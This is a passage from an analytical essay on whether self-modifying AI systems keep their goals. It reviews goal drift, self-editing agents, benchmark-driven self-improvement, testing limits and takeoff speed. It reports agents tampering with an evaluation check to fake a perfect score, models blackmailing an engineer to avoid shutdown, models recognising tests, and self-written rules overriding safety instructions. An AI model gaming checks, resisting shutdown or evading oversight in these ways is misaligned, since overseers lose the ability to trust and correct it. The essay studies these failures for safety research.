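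The damage grows because the agent discounts the future. At the start, it values a unit of utility 500 steps away at less than 0.007. It therefore sees almost no loss in a modification that will ruin its later behaviour, and may make that modification if it tolerates small errors. An agent that discounts more heavily can deteriorate faster.

Inaccurate knowledge, by contrast, causes losses that do not grow with time. If the agent always chooses the action it judges best, but its utility function is wrong by 0.01 per step, it may lose up to 2 of the 100. Errors in its beliefs about the world can cause large losses from the start. With the same γ, an agent whose beliefs are off by one percentage point may in the worst case lose at least half of the 100.

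An agent that lacks knowledge may therefore serve its goal badly forever without losing it, whereas one that lacks the resources to optimise may lose it. Wang blames displaced goals on shortages of both knowledge and resources. In his argument, mistaken beliefs lead a system to derive harmful subgoals, and limited resources prevent it from checking each derived goal against its origin. The second step is the one that resembles Tětek and colleagues' result.

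This gives Wang some limited support. Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case and say that not every such agent will do this badly. They assume that nobody corrects the agent along the way. They also measure the loss against a utility function, which NARS doesn't have. But given their result, we can no longer infer from Everitt's theorem that a nearly rational agent will nearly keep its goals.

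### Can a designer lock the goals in place?

Designers who cannot rely on a system to want to keep its goals might forbid it to change them. Nivel and colleagues did this with AERA's drives. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* keeps the rule for EXPAI but concedes that careful implementation cannot prevent every way of bypassing a drive.

Goertzel expects the adaptable parts of a human-level system to work around the fixed ones, and he also doubts that the fixed parts would stay fixed. A system that deals with people and other AIs can ask, bribe or persuade one of them to change what it cannot change itself. Having a second AI guard the first helps only if that second AI has good motivations. Human goals are also so ambiguous and changeable that a precise copy of them, locked into a machine, would probably be incoherent.

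These are good reasons to doubt that locking the drives is enough, but they don't show that it is useless. A designer who knows that the drives in memory are the ones she wrote can at least compare the system's behaviour with them. If the system may rewrite the drives, she first has to work out what it is now trying to do.

Some recent theory also suggests that any scheme for safe self-modification needs something to stay fixed. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when a system that rewrites itself can still learn reliably from limited evidence. (The lead author is Charles Wang of Columbia University, not Pei Wang.) They prove that reliable learning can be guaranteed for every possible source of data only if there is a limit on the complexity of all the predictors the system could reach by modifying itself.

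One example is a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labelling of 10 points. If a teacher corrects the learner on 10 cases and it then gets all 10 right, that is no evidence that it will get an eleventh right, because it could have fit any corrections. If the learner can also raise the degree whenever doing so improves its score, each change looks sensible, yet it may end up memorising its lessons without learning anything from them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to correction by people, and warns that self-modification can leave human feedback "toothless". This can happen even if the agent doesn't resist correction.

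The guarantee concerns the worst case, and Charles Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often generalise well even though they are complex enough to memorise a great deal. They propose two checks, one requiring a clear improvement on separate test data and the other capping complexity. The checks work only if the agent cannot weaken them, which it may have a reason to do. They suggest making the checks unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or applying the same test to any change in the checks themselves, but say they have not solved the resulting regress. AERA's locked executive is one way to stop the regress, while Goertzel's metagoals, which may revise themselves only in shrinking steps, are an attempt to tolerate it.

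### The same goal with less influence

A goal can lose its influence even if its wording doesn't change, as AERA's drives can when the system lowers their priority. Language-model agents now provide many examples, because their goal is typically written in a fixed block of instructions while the text around it grows.

Arike and colleagues, in *Technical Report* (2025), gave agents a goal and then long tasks under pressure to pursue a different one. All the agents tended to drift further from the goal under these conditions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund for 30 steps, with instructions to maximise profit, while messages and news urged it to reduce emissions instead. The study scored drift from 0 (all the money in stocks that fitted the instructions) to 1 (all of it in stocks that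 conflicted with them). GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, drifted, while the others stayed at practically zero.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Their instructions were still to maximise profit, but several models continued GPT-4o-mini's drift. Others seemed to recognise the right goal but did not fully act on it. In a related test, again after a takeover from GPT-4o-mini, models had to pursue low emissions for a while and then return to profit. Most put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the green ones they already held, although their instructions covered existing holdings. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in the longest version.

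None of these agents modified itself. Only the transcript changed, so the results clearly show that a goal can lose influence while its wording stays the same. When Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal with an emissions goal partway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Qwen may just have been continuing the pattern in the transcript, since the same model also readily took up another agent's drift. An observer could easily misread such a result as an agent defending its goal.

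*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation in agents that do edit themselves. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user whose email, calendar, finances and health records filled 89 files. While doing ordinary tasks and receiving feedback, an agent could revise one part of itself: its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. Das and colleagues then stopped the revisions and tested the agent alongside a counterpart that had never changed.

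Agents that edited their instructions often wrote themselves a rule to do one task better, using a word such as "always", and in later tasks followed that rule over the safety instructions they had started with. Tools were the most dangerous thing to revise. One agent built a tool that hid sensitive details only if whoever used it asked for that. An agent can call such a tool with innocent reasoning and still disclose what it shouldn't, so a supervisor who reads only the reasoning may miss the fault.

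The self-editing agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while their unchanged counterparts failed none. These figures are a poor guide to how often such failures happen, because Das and colleagues used an automated search to find cases in which the changed agent failed and the unchanged one didn't. The full set of candidate tests is a better guide, although the search had been steering those tasks towards failure too. Over 3,435 attempts each, the self-editing agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the unchanged agents 833 times (24%). The edits did make the agents more useful, raising the share of test tasks they completed from 36% to 47% in the selected cases.

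### Drift through memory, skills and training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) had already compared several ways an agent may change itself for the worse. In its most striking memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% when given its own notes, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The comparison agent had no notes, so some of the effect might come from any long block of coding advice, regardless of who wrote it.

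Another experiment followed a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable for the first 50. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds produce high ratings. By the sixtieth conversation its safety had collapsed. In an agent that trained its own underlying model, the safety score slipped gradually over 200 training steps. This kind of decline can occur even when the training data contain nothing openly harmful. A limit on the pace of change, such as Goertzel proposes, might give people time to notice the gradual decline. It would help with the sudden one only if the limit treated a single new belief about refunds as a large change.

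Shao and colleagues tried simple repairs. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training after self-training raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%. Neither repair restored safety to its original level.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of an agent's saved skills by erasing everything else between tasks. They tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods. All 21 saved at least one unsafe skill, and 15 later caused harm in a fresh session with only innocent requests. Half of the tasks the agents learned from were deliberately malicious, so the experiment shows that unsafe skills persist but provides much less evidence about whether agents learn them unprompted. For one agent, checking skills both when they were saved and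 when they were retrieved cut the rate of harm in the fresh session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

Harmful lessons can also become part of the improvement method itself. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on hyperagents, which rewrite their own improvement procedure. After a hyperagent learned from contaminated tasks to give an instruction to skip a safeguard, its successors inherited the instruction and kept it even as they continued to evolve on clean tasks. Pu and colleagues find that researchers studying reused improvement methods focus more on capability gains than on whether constraints survive.

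These results fit Wang's expectation that experience can displace what a designer put in. They barely test Muehlhauser's, because nobody gave these agents a clear choice between keeping a final goal and giving it up. The newer models were steadier in the investment test, which looks like what he would predict as agents become more capable, but better training in following instructions would explain it just as well. Elsewhere, capability did not reliably protect models from being misled. When Shao and colleagues gave leading models memories of past successes that rewarded the wrong behaviour, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most easily misled, despite being one of the strongest, and GPT-5 was the least.

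### How far this carries over to AERA, NARS and Hyperon

Most of these experiments measured refusals, privacy or honesty, which developers train into a model, rather than a top-level goal like those in AERA or NARS. The agents also store lessons as free text, which a language model reinterprets each time. A lesson beginning with "always" can outrank the safety instructions because it is more recent or more emphatic, and AERA has no equivalent of this. A new model in AERA starts with low reliability, and the executive keeps reinserting the drives into the system.

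Suppose an AERA system answers a shop's customers. It has a drive to serve them well and a top-level model that counts a high rating as success. The system would soon learn that refunds lead to high ratings. Because this is true, the learned model's reliability would rise with every refund, and the model would also satisfy all five of EXPAI's conditions. The shop would lose money on refunds even though the drive stayed exactly as the designer wrote it. Another drive, to protect the shop's income, could prevent this, but only if the system predicted the conflict and gave that drive enough weight.

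NARS might be slower to go wrong. With the figures from the taxi example, one grateful customer would not make it act, but two would. NARS could then keep giving refunds after ratings had ceased to matter, which would be goal alienation. The investment results apply less well to NARS, because Arike and colleagues traced much of the drift to a language model's tendency to match patterns in a long text, and NARS does not choose its actions that way.

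Hyperon, at least in its OmegaClaw agents, is the closest to the systems in these experiments, because those agents contain a large language model and write to a long-term memory. The results for memory and skills should therefore apply to them fairly directly. The results also point to a possible gap in Goertzel's measure of how securely a system holds a goal. The planned version of the measure counts missing and disconnected pieces, but in the assistants that Das and colleagues tested, a newer rule could overrule the safety instructions without removing them, so such a count might not detect the problem.

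The paired design that Das and colleagues used would suit all three systems. Engineers would copy the system before a period of learning, keep the copy unchanged, and later give both versions the same tasks, including some in which an original goal conflicts with something the system has since learned to do. They would only need to compare what the two versions do, without reading their goals. The existing tests last 30 or 40 steps or 100 conversations, which is short by the tradition's standards, as AERA's designers want systems that run for years. Because NARS may handle the same task differently each time, its testers would have to run each version many times to tell a lasting change in its goals from ordinary variation.

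## Can teaching and testing replace proof?

A paired test can show that a system has drifted from its original goals. If the system passes, its goals may be sound, or the test may have been too short to expose the fault. Wang and the EXPAI researchers would still rely on teaching and testing, since they think nobody can prove in advance how a learning system will behave in an open world.

### What a clean record supports

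Suppose engineers test the greenhouse system n times and never see it break a constraint. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 95% confidence, the engineers can rule out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest p they cannot rule out is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn) and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So 3,000 clean trials support a claimed failure rate below 0.1%, but not one much lower than that.

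How good that bound is depends on how the system is used. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day could still fail once a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the engineers would need three million clean trials.

If the system learned something important after trial 2,900, only the last 100 trials describe the present system, and they support a bound of 3% rather than 0.1%. If the system changes materially every night and the engineers can run 3,000 trials a day, they have to start over each morning, and the 0.1% bound they reach by evening is out of date after that night's change.

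The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the system will meet and that somebody notices every failure. Running one scenario 3,000 times may be worth little more than running it once. If a pesticide slowly damaged workers' lungs, no failure would be recorded for years.

The risk of accepting a harmful change also grows when a system tries many changes and keeps those that pass a test. If each harmful change has a 5% chance of passing, and the system tries 100 harmful changes, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%.

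### When earlier evidence carries over

AERA and EXPAI change in small steps, so most of the system that passed the earlier tests is still there after each one. That is a good reason to keep the old evidence if the steps are small in their effect on behaviour. Suppose a change can affect what the system does in at most a fraction q of situations. Everywhere else it acts as before, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + q

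If 3,000 clean trials gave a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, and a new granule about misting matters in at most one situation in 1,000, the new bound is 0.2% without further testing. The engineers can get a tighter bound by testing only the affected situations. If a change affects 1% of situations and the system passes 300 trials in them without a failure, the failure rate there is below about 1%. The change then adds only 0.01 percentage points to the overall bound, at slightly lower confidence.

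All this depends on knowing q. It is easier to estimate in AERA than in most designs, because a model runs only when something matches one of its patterns, and engineers could count those matches in recorded data. But a model's predictions trigger other models, and its jobs compete for computing time with jobs that might have revealed a danger. The allowances also add up, so a hundred untested changes that each affect one situation in 1,000 raise the bound from 0.1% to 10.1%.

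EXPAI's rule that changes must be fine-grained limits the size of each edit, not q. The customer-service agent added just one belief when it concluded that refunds bring high ratings. To reuse old tests, engineers need a limit on what a change can do, however small the edit is.

Changes to how a system improves itself are the hardest case because they may affect every later change. Pu and colleagues conclude that after such a change, people must reassess the evaluations and safeguards that govern later updates. They propose comparing runs that continue with the old method to runs that continue with the revised one, on matched budgets. This would show whether the revision helped, but separate tests would be needed to show that it left the constraints intact.

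### Benchmarks in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues made the best-known attempt to keep the Gödel machine's self-rewriting without its proofs. They thought it impossible in practice to prove most changes to an AI system beneficial. An extra tool for running tests, for example, would seem to help a coding agent but may confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. They therefore let their coding agent make changes to itself and measured the results.

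The system starts with one agent, which consists of a frozen language model and a simple program that lets it run commands and edit files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
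4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and in the main experiment the strongest agents went on to a total of 200.
5. The system archives every new agent that still works, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. These improvements still worked with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of tasks with the original program and 59.5% with the evolved one.

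Testing also let the developers keep versions that a Gödel machine would have rejected. Twice in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored worse than its parent, but its descendants later outscored all earlier versions. Requiring an improvement at every step would have ended that lineage. The developers could safely keep the weaker versions because they ran them in a sandbox. AERA, by contrast, tries out its changes while it is running the greenhouse.

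The Polyglot results illustrate a weakness of choosing agents by their test scores. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks the system used to compare agents, but only 30.7% of the full set, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. The drop in the best agent's score is probably partly due to luck. If 80 equally good agents each had a 30% chance of solving any task, the best score among them on 50 tasks would be about 46%. An agent chosen for its score should therefore be tested again on new tasks before anyone relies on that score.

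The developers ran every agent in isolation with strict time limits, confined its changes to its own code, and recorded every version's ancestry. They monitored the runs but did not approve each change. They found no harmful behaviour but warned that if a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as safety, the loop could amplify the fault over generations.

### A perfect score with the fault still there

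The developers saw a harmless version of this. Their language model sometimes wrote that it had run a software test when it had not, and invented the result. They had the system try to fix this fault and scored each new agent from 0 to 2 with an automatic check. One agent scored 1.67 by dealing with some of the invented results. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by interfering with the records the check relied on, without fixing the underlying fault.

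The developers had told the agents to leave that part alone and had hidden the check's code from them. The developers found that agents cheated this way more often when they could see the code.

More trials would not have helped, because an agent that cheats the check 3,000 times gets the same bound of 0.1% as an honest one. The cheating showed up in the agent's code, which is an argument for systems whose changes people can read. The agent could also edit the code that kept the records, which is an argument for fixed parts. The developers suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system, similar to AERA's executive.

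AERA's executive itself calculates the reliability of every model, so a learned model cannot falsify its own record in this way. The system could still influence what its sensors report. If one of the sprayers wets the thermometer, misting will produce good readings whether or not it helps the plants, and the executive will rate the misting model as highly reliable.

### What the successors measure

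An agent that scores well on tests may not produce good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from a group at the Saudi university KAUST, tries to account for this. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an agent together with all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the Huxley-Gödel Machine's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so this system too has to rely on past performance, estimating the value from descendants it has already tested. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) builds on this approach with a method it calls comparative evolution.

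Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents address a related assumption. The Darwin Gödel Machine can treat a coding score as a measure of its skill at improving itself because editing itself is a coding task. That reasoning fails outside coding. When predicting which research papers a conference would accept, the original machine had a median score of 0, a version that people had customised for the task reached 0.59, and hyperagents reached 0.71. Part of the hyperagents' early gain again came from learning the answer format.

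One hyperagent's notes show experience-based verification working as its advocates hope. After an edit, the agent's accuracy on the paper task fell from 61% to 52%, and it accepted 94% of the papers. The agent identified the edit as an overcorrection in its notes, and the next revision introduced stricter grounds for rejection. This error was easy to measure, harmless and reversible, but few of the errors that worry alignment researchers are all three.

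*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) makes the general point that benchmark gains alone establish neither safety nor improvement beyond the tasks tested. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore answers one part of the case for proof, by showing that a system can make large, useful improvements to itself without proving anything. Its coding scores are almost no evidence of whether a system can keep its constraints without proof.

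### Teaching reasons

Wang expects more from education than from testing. Language models have recently made it possible to run proper experiments on whether a machine would apply a moral lesson to a situation unlike any it was taught with.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, put AI models into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence of his affair. Models from across the industry sometimes used this evidence to blackmail him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) then trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They measured the training material in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

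| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| none added | – | 22% |
| examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| similar examples that also give ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| a larger set of examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model learned surprisingly little from examples of correct behaviour alone, even though every example showed an AI in a situation much like the test. Most of the improvement came from adding the reasons for that behaviour.

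The advice experiment is the best evidence for Wang's view. In the lessons, the model only discussed a dilemma that a person had, but in the test it had the dilemma itself and could act. Although it had never practised this, it behaved as well as a model trained on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test, and it did better on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the lessons mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

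These results fit Steunebrink's view that a system has to understand its constraints, but they do not show that the model behaves well because of the reasons it gives. Kutasov and colleagues studied the explanations the model gives users, and a model could learn to give good explanations separately from learning to act well.

They also tested something close to Minai's proposal to teach values early. Before teaching a model to converse, they had it read documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. But the model had already read an enormous amount of ordinary text, including fiction about dangerous machines, so the study did not test teaching a model good values from the very beginning.

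The lessons lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That is encouraging, but it is not a hard test of Wang's theory, because the researchers had chosen that stage to make the model more harmless. Wang expects goals to shift through experience that no teacher selects. The coding agent had that sort of experience, and its refusals of harmful requests fell by almost half once it consulted its own notes.

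Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model directly on cases like the test improved its test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The training made the test less useful for detecting the problem and left most of the problem in place. An EXPAI teacher who gives a lesson on every failed test would run the same risk.

Seven months later, their Anthropic colleague Lindsey (2026) was less hopeful about alignment training in general, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Lindsey describes what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of lessons and reported the ones that carried over, which they do not claim to understand fully. Both accounts support Wang's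 modest claim that teachers can influence what a system becomes, but neither gives a teacher a way to know how widely a lesson will carry over before testing it.

AI systems may be able to devise better training methods than people can. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could improve their methods only because someone had already built a good measure of each failure, and help is most needed with failures that nobody knows how to measure.

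### When a system suspects a test

A test is most informative when the system behaves as it would anywhere else. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have solved misalignment, with a misalignment score of 0%. The model turned out to have become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic had also trained it on synthetic dilemmas similar to the test. They found that in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5.

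Suppose that a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of its trials. The suspicion may not change its behaviour, but unless testers can show that it doesn't, they can rely only on the other 4% of trials. If 3,000 trials produced no failures, only 120 of them would count, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%. Even those 120 may be misleading, because trials that do not look like tests may differ from ordinary use in other ways.

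Reading a model's written reasoning used to be a partial remedy, because a model that was behaving well only for the testers might write that down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, points out that people need oversight to audit a model before release, monitor it in use and investigate incidents afterwards. Each of these tasks is harder when the model doesn't write out its reasoning.

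Claude Opus 4.5 did very well on most of Anthropic's measures of alignment, but Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which the model would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. In May 2026, they judged that models were not yet capable enough for a failure such as a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic.

A self-improving system is meant to become more capable. If its limited ability is the main reason to think it safe, each successful improvement weakens that reason, even if the system still passes every test.

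### The reply open to the AGI researchers

AERA's and NARS's designers can object that this evidence comes from a different kind of machine. By the time a language model is tested, it has already learned a vast amount that nobody supervised, including a good idea of what an AI safety test looks like. A system that grows from a small seed starts with no knowledge of tests. Its teachers can examine it from the first day, before it could deceive anyone, and watch each value take shape. They can also read what it has learned, because NARS and AERA store it in explicit form.

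This is a serious reply because early tests avoid the problem of the system suspecting that it is being tested, provided that the teachers finish before it learns what a test is. The advantage applies least to Goertzel's OmegaClaw agents, which contain a language model and so start with its knowledge of tests.

The contrast with neural networks is weaker than it was. Since the Claude 4 models of 2025, Anthropic has assessed alignment during training as well as after it. Kutasov and colleagues followed several versions of a model through a whole stage of training. Lindsey's team is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity without relying on what the model writes. These methods are imperfect, but developers have applied them to systems far more capable than any the AGI researchers have grown from a seed.

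The reply has little evidence from systems large enough to matter. S1, AERA's interviewing agent, had little opportunity to misbehave, and EXPAI's pressure tests have only been proposed. It is also unclear whether people could still read a system's knowledge after years of growth. If a teacher checked one belief a minute for eight hours every working day, she would need more than eight years to check a million beliefs, and the system would have changed long before she finished. An EXPAI system may also compile its most reliable granules into native code, which would make the knowledge it uses most the hardest to read.

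Researchers could settle some of this with an experiment on NARS, an existing system. One team would raise several copies and secretly teach some of them a harmful goal. A second team would have full access to each copy's memory and, without watching it act, would predict which copies would misbehave and when. A third team would make the same predictions from behaviour alone. If the second team did much better, and continued to do so as the systems grew, the result would justify the designers' reliance on readable knowledge.

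Because a self-modifying system changes over time, a ten-year record of its behavior covers a series of different systems, and only the latest is about to act. To predict what it will do from that record, observers must assume that values formed early will last, and no experiment can remove the need for that assumption. The argument for testing therefore depends on the argument for stable goals.

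### Proving a few things

Engineers could also prove a few properties and test the rest. Chen, Licheng Wang and Qu rank the signals that guide self-improvement from most to least dependable, starting with formal verifiers and ending with a system's assessment of itself. They find that self-improvement has worked best where the signal is strong. A designer who wants strong evidence about a constraint should therefore look for a part that a verifier can check.

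Take the property that the drives in memory are the ones the designer wrote. To show that it will always hold, engineers prove two things:

1. The property is true when the system starts.
2. Every operation that the executive can perform leaves it true.

The property then holds after any number of operations, whatever the system has learned in the meantime, so changes to the system's knowledge do not weaken the proof. Test results, however, can become out of date after one important change.

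A proof of this kind also avoids the main theoretical obstacles to self-modification. Löb's theorem causes trouble when a system has to verify a successor that reasons as it does, but here people or a separate program prove the property once, for an executive that never changes. The theorem of Moser and colleagues rules out a procedure that correctly judges every update when updates can be arbitrary programs. The engineers do not need such a procedure, because they can restrict the permitted operations until the property holds by design.

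The proof requires part of the system to stay fixed, which Goertzel doubts will work at the human level. It also assumes that the hardware works and that nobody edits the files from outside. A guarantee that the drives are intact does not establish how much influence they still have.

A more useful proof would connect the fixed part to an action. Suppose the greenhouse has a motion sensor, and a simple circuit keeps the sprayers off while the sensor detects a person in the aisle. Engineers can prove that the circuit does this. They cannot prove that the sensor detects everyone, but they can test it by having people walk through the aisle 3,000 times. If it never misses anyone, its failure rate in such conditions is below 0.1%. The system's learning does not alter the sensor or the circuit, so these trials stay relevant however much the system changes.

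The arrangement has a weak point, because the system still decides when to request misting. Suppose the sensor tends to miss people who stand still. The system may learn that its requests succeed when workers are standing still, and make more of them then. The sensor would work as well as before, but it would face its hardest cases far more often than in the tests. Engineers would have to test the sensor on the situations the system creates, as well as on people walking past.

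Many harms cannot be ruled out by proof, because nobody can write down a property that covers every way of misleading a manager or slowly damaging someone's health. For these, people have to rely on their own judgement or another AI system's, and judgement is much further down the ranking. If systems do improve fastest where the available signal is strongest, they will probably get better at coding and mathematics faster than anyone can confirm that they still treat people well.

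Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, would deal with this by keeping researchers involved at every stage, from choosing the problem and building the benchmark to analysing the errors. They argue that this is safer and faster than letting a system improve itself, because people can steer each step and contribute skills AI still lacks. They also hope AI systems that are superhuman at machine learning theory could help make provably safe AI possible.

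Their proposal to keep people involved at every step works only for systems that change slowly enough for people to follow. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new versions in two weeks, or about six a day, which is few enough for a person to read the changes in each. AERA may create several new models after every surprise, and that may be too fast for people to follow.

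## Does growth stay gradual?

AERA's designers expect systems like it to grow gradually, because learning adds small pieces of knowledge, uses scarce resources and has to wait for events in the world. Since the 1960s, other researchers have argued that a machine able to improve machines could quickly surpass its makers.

### Small steps and scarce resources

*Cumulative Learning With Causal-Relational Models* (Thórisson and Talbot, 2018) explains how a system like AERA could keep improving without sudden jumps. The system has a working set of models that it acts on and a second set that it uses to test variations. Suppose the greenhouse system's working model predicts that misting cools the air, and the prediction fails on a humid day. The system creates a variant that applies only in dry air. Whenever the original runs, the system also works out what the variant would have predicted. It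 moves the variant into the working set if the variant does better and deletes it otherwise. After a correct prediction, the system tests a more general variant in the same way.

Thórisson and Talbot conclude that the system's abilities grow "in relatively small but frequent steps", and that a system that models itself could improve itself just as safely. But the pace of growth depends on the frequency of the steps as well as their size. If each step made a system 0.1% more capable, ten steps a day would make it 1% more capable each day, while a thousand steps a day would make it 2.7 times as capable each day. They set no upper limit on the frequency. In a footnote, they call the speed of model building critically important in practice, but leave it outside the paper's focus. They also expect earlier knowledge to speed up later learning, which is a reason to expect growth to accelerate.

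The argument from scarce resources is more promising. *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, 2013) names three resources that every real machine runs short of: energy, time and input (observations of the outside world). Input is the hardest to speed up. A greenhouse system learning how watering affects a tomato crop may get only three or four results a year, and a faster computer will not make the tomatoes ripen sooner.

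An owner with 1,000 greenhouses could partly get round this by pooling their results, which would give her thousands a year. Steunebrink and colleagues mention copying only in a footnote, where they warn that keeping the copies synchronised would be very hard.

They also want machines to have a built-in drive to use less time and energy. A person who has just learned to tie shoelaces may need ten seconds, and after practice only three, without having learned anything new about knots. AERA can do something similar by compiling a reliable skill into faster code, and it can use the time it saves to learn more. A robot can speed up only so much because its motors have a maximum speed. If it takes nine seconds to choose an action and one second to carry it out, faster code can make it almost ten times as fast at most. A system that works entirely inside a computer has much more room to speed up.

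*Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, 2015) uses the scarcity of resources to answer the "fast takeoff" hypothesis that a roughly human-level AI could improve immensely within seconds, hours or days. Bieger and colleagues argue that the first AGI will start out like a baby, with no experience and only the resources that people give it. To grow explosively, it would have to acquire more hardware, software, knowledge or skill, and its makers could notice this and stop it while it was still too naive to charm or deceive them. They accept that a system could gain vast knowledge once it could both read and use the internet. But they argue that people will get an opportunity to intervene, because even the most grandiose predictions do not have a system go from harmless to catastrophic in a single step.

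This argument is about the number of steps, but people's chance to intervene depends on how long those steps take. If ten steps separate a harmless system from a dangerous one, its makers have most of a year when each step takes a month, but the system could take all ten overnight when each takes an hour. The comparison with a baby also suits AERA and NARS much better than language models, which do not start out naive.

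### Waiting for the world

In 2025, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton made the point about experience more generally. They expect AI systems to learn increasingly from their own actions, and physical actions take time. Even if an AI designs a new drug, doctors still have to test it on patients and wait for the results. Silver and Sutton thought such delays might naturally slow self-improvement.

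Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated the effect. His agents search for discoveries among many hypotheses, most of them useless, and some hypotheses become available only after earlier discoveries. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses, but every agent needs the same time to test one. The chance that an agent picks a productive hypothesis is

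β + (1 − β) × r

where β is its intelligence, from 0 to 1, and r is the share of available hypotheses that are productive. If r is 0.1, an agent with a β of 0.1 picks a productive hypothesis 19% of the time. A perfect agent always does, so it makes progress about five times as fast. Its advantage over this particular rival can never exceed ten, however rare the productive hypotheses are. In the simulations, the perfect agent finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, but needed 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

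That result follows largely from the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test. Real scientists sometimes find a quicker test, run several at once or learn more from each. The simulation is more useful as a guide to where delays matter. Doctors have to test a drug in living bodies, but a programmer can test a change to a program on a computer. Luuk agrees that purely digital work weakens the protection slow tests provide, and recommends designs that "put physics in the loop". Much of AI research is digital, so the tradition's best reason to expect slow growth applies only weakly to the skill a system needs to improve AI.

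### An agent that finds large self-changes costly

*The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (2026), a paper for the 2026 AGI conference, looks for a brake inside the agent. It concerns active inference, a theory of how agents perceive, learn and act. As *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) explains, such an agent has a model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations, and it adjusts its beliefs so that they explain those observations as well as possible. It also has preferences about what it will observe, and it chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

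expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

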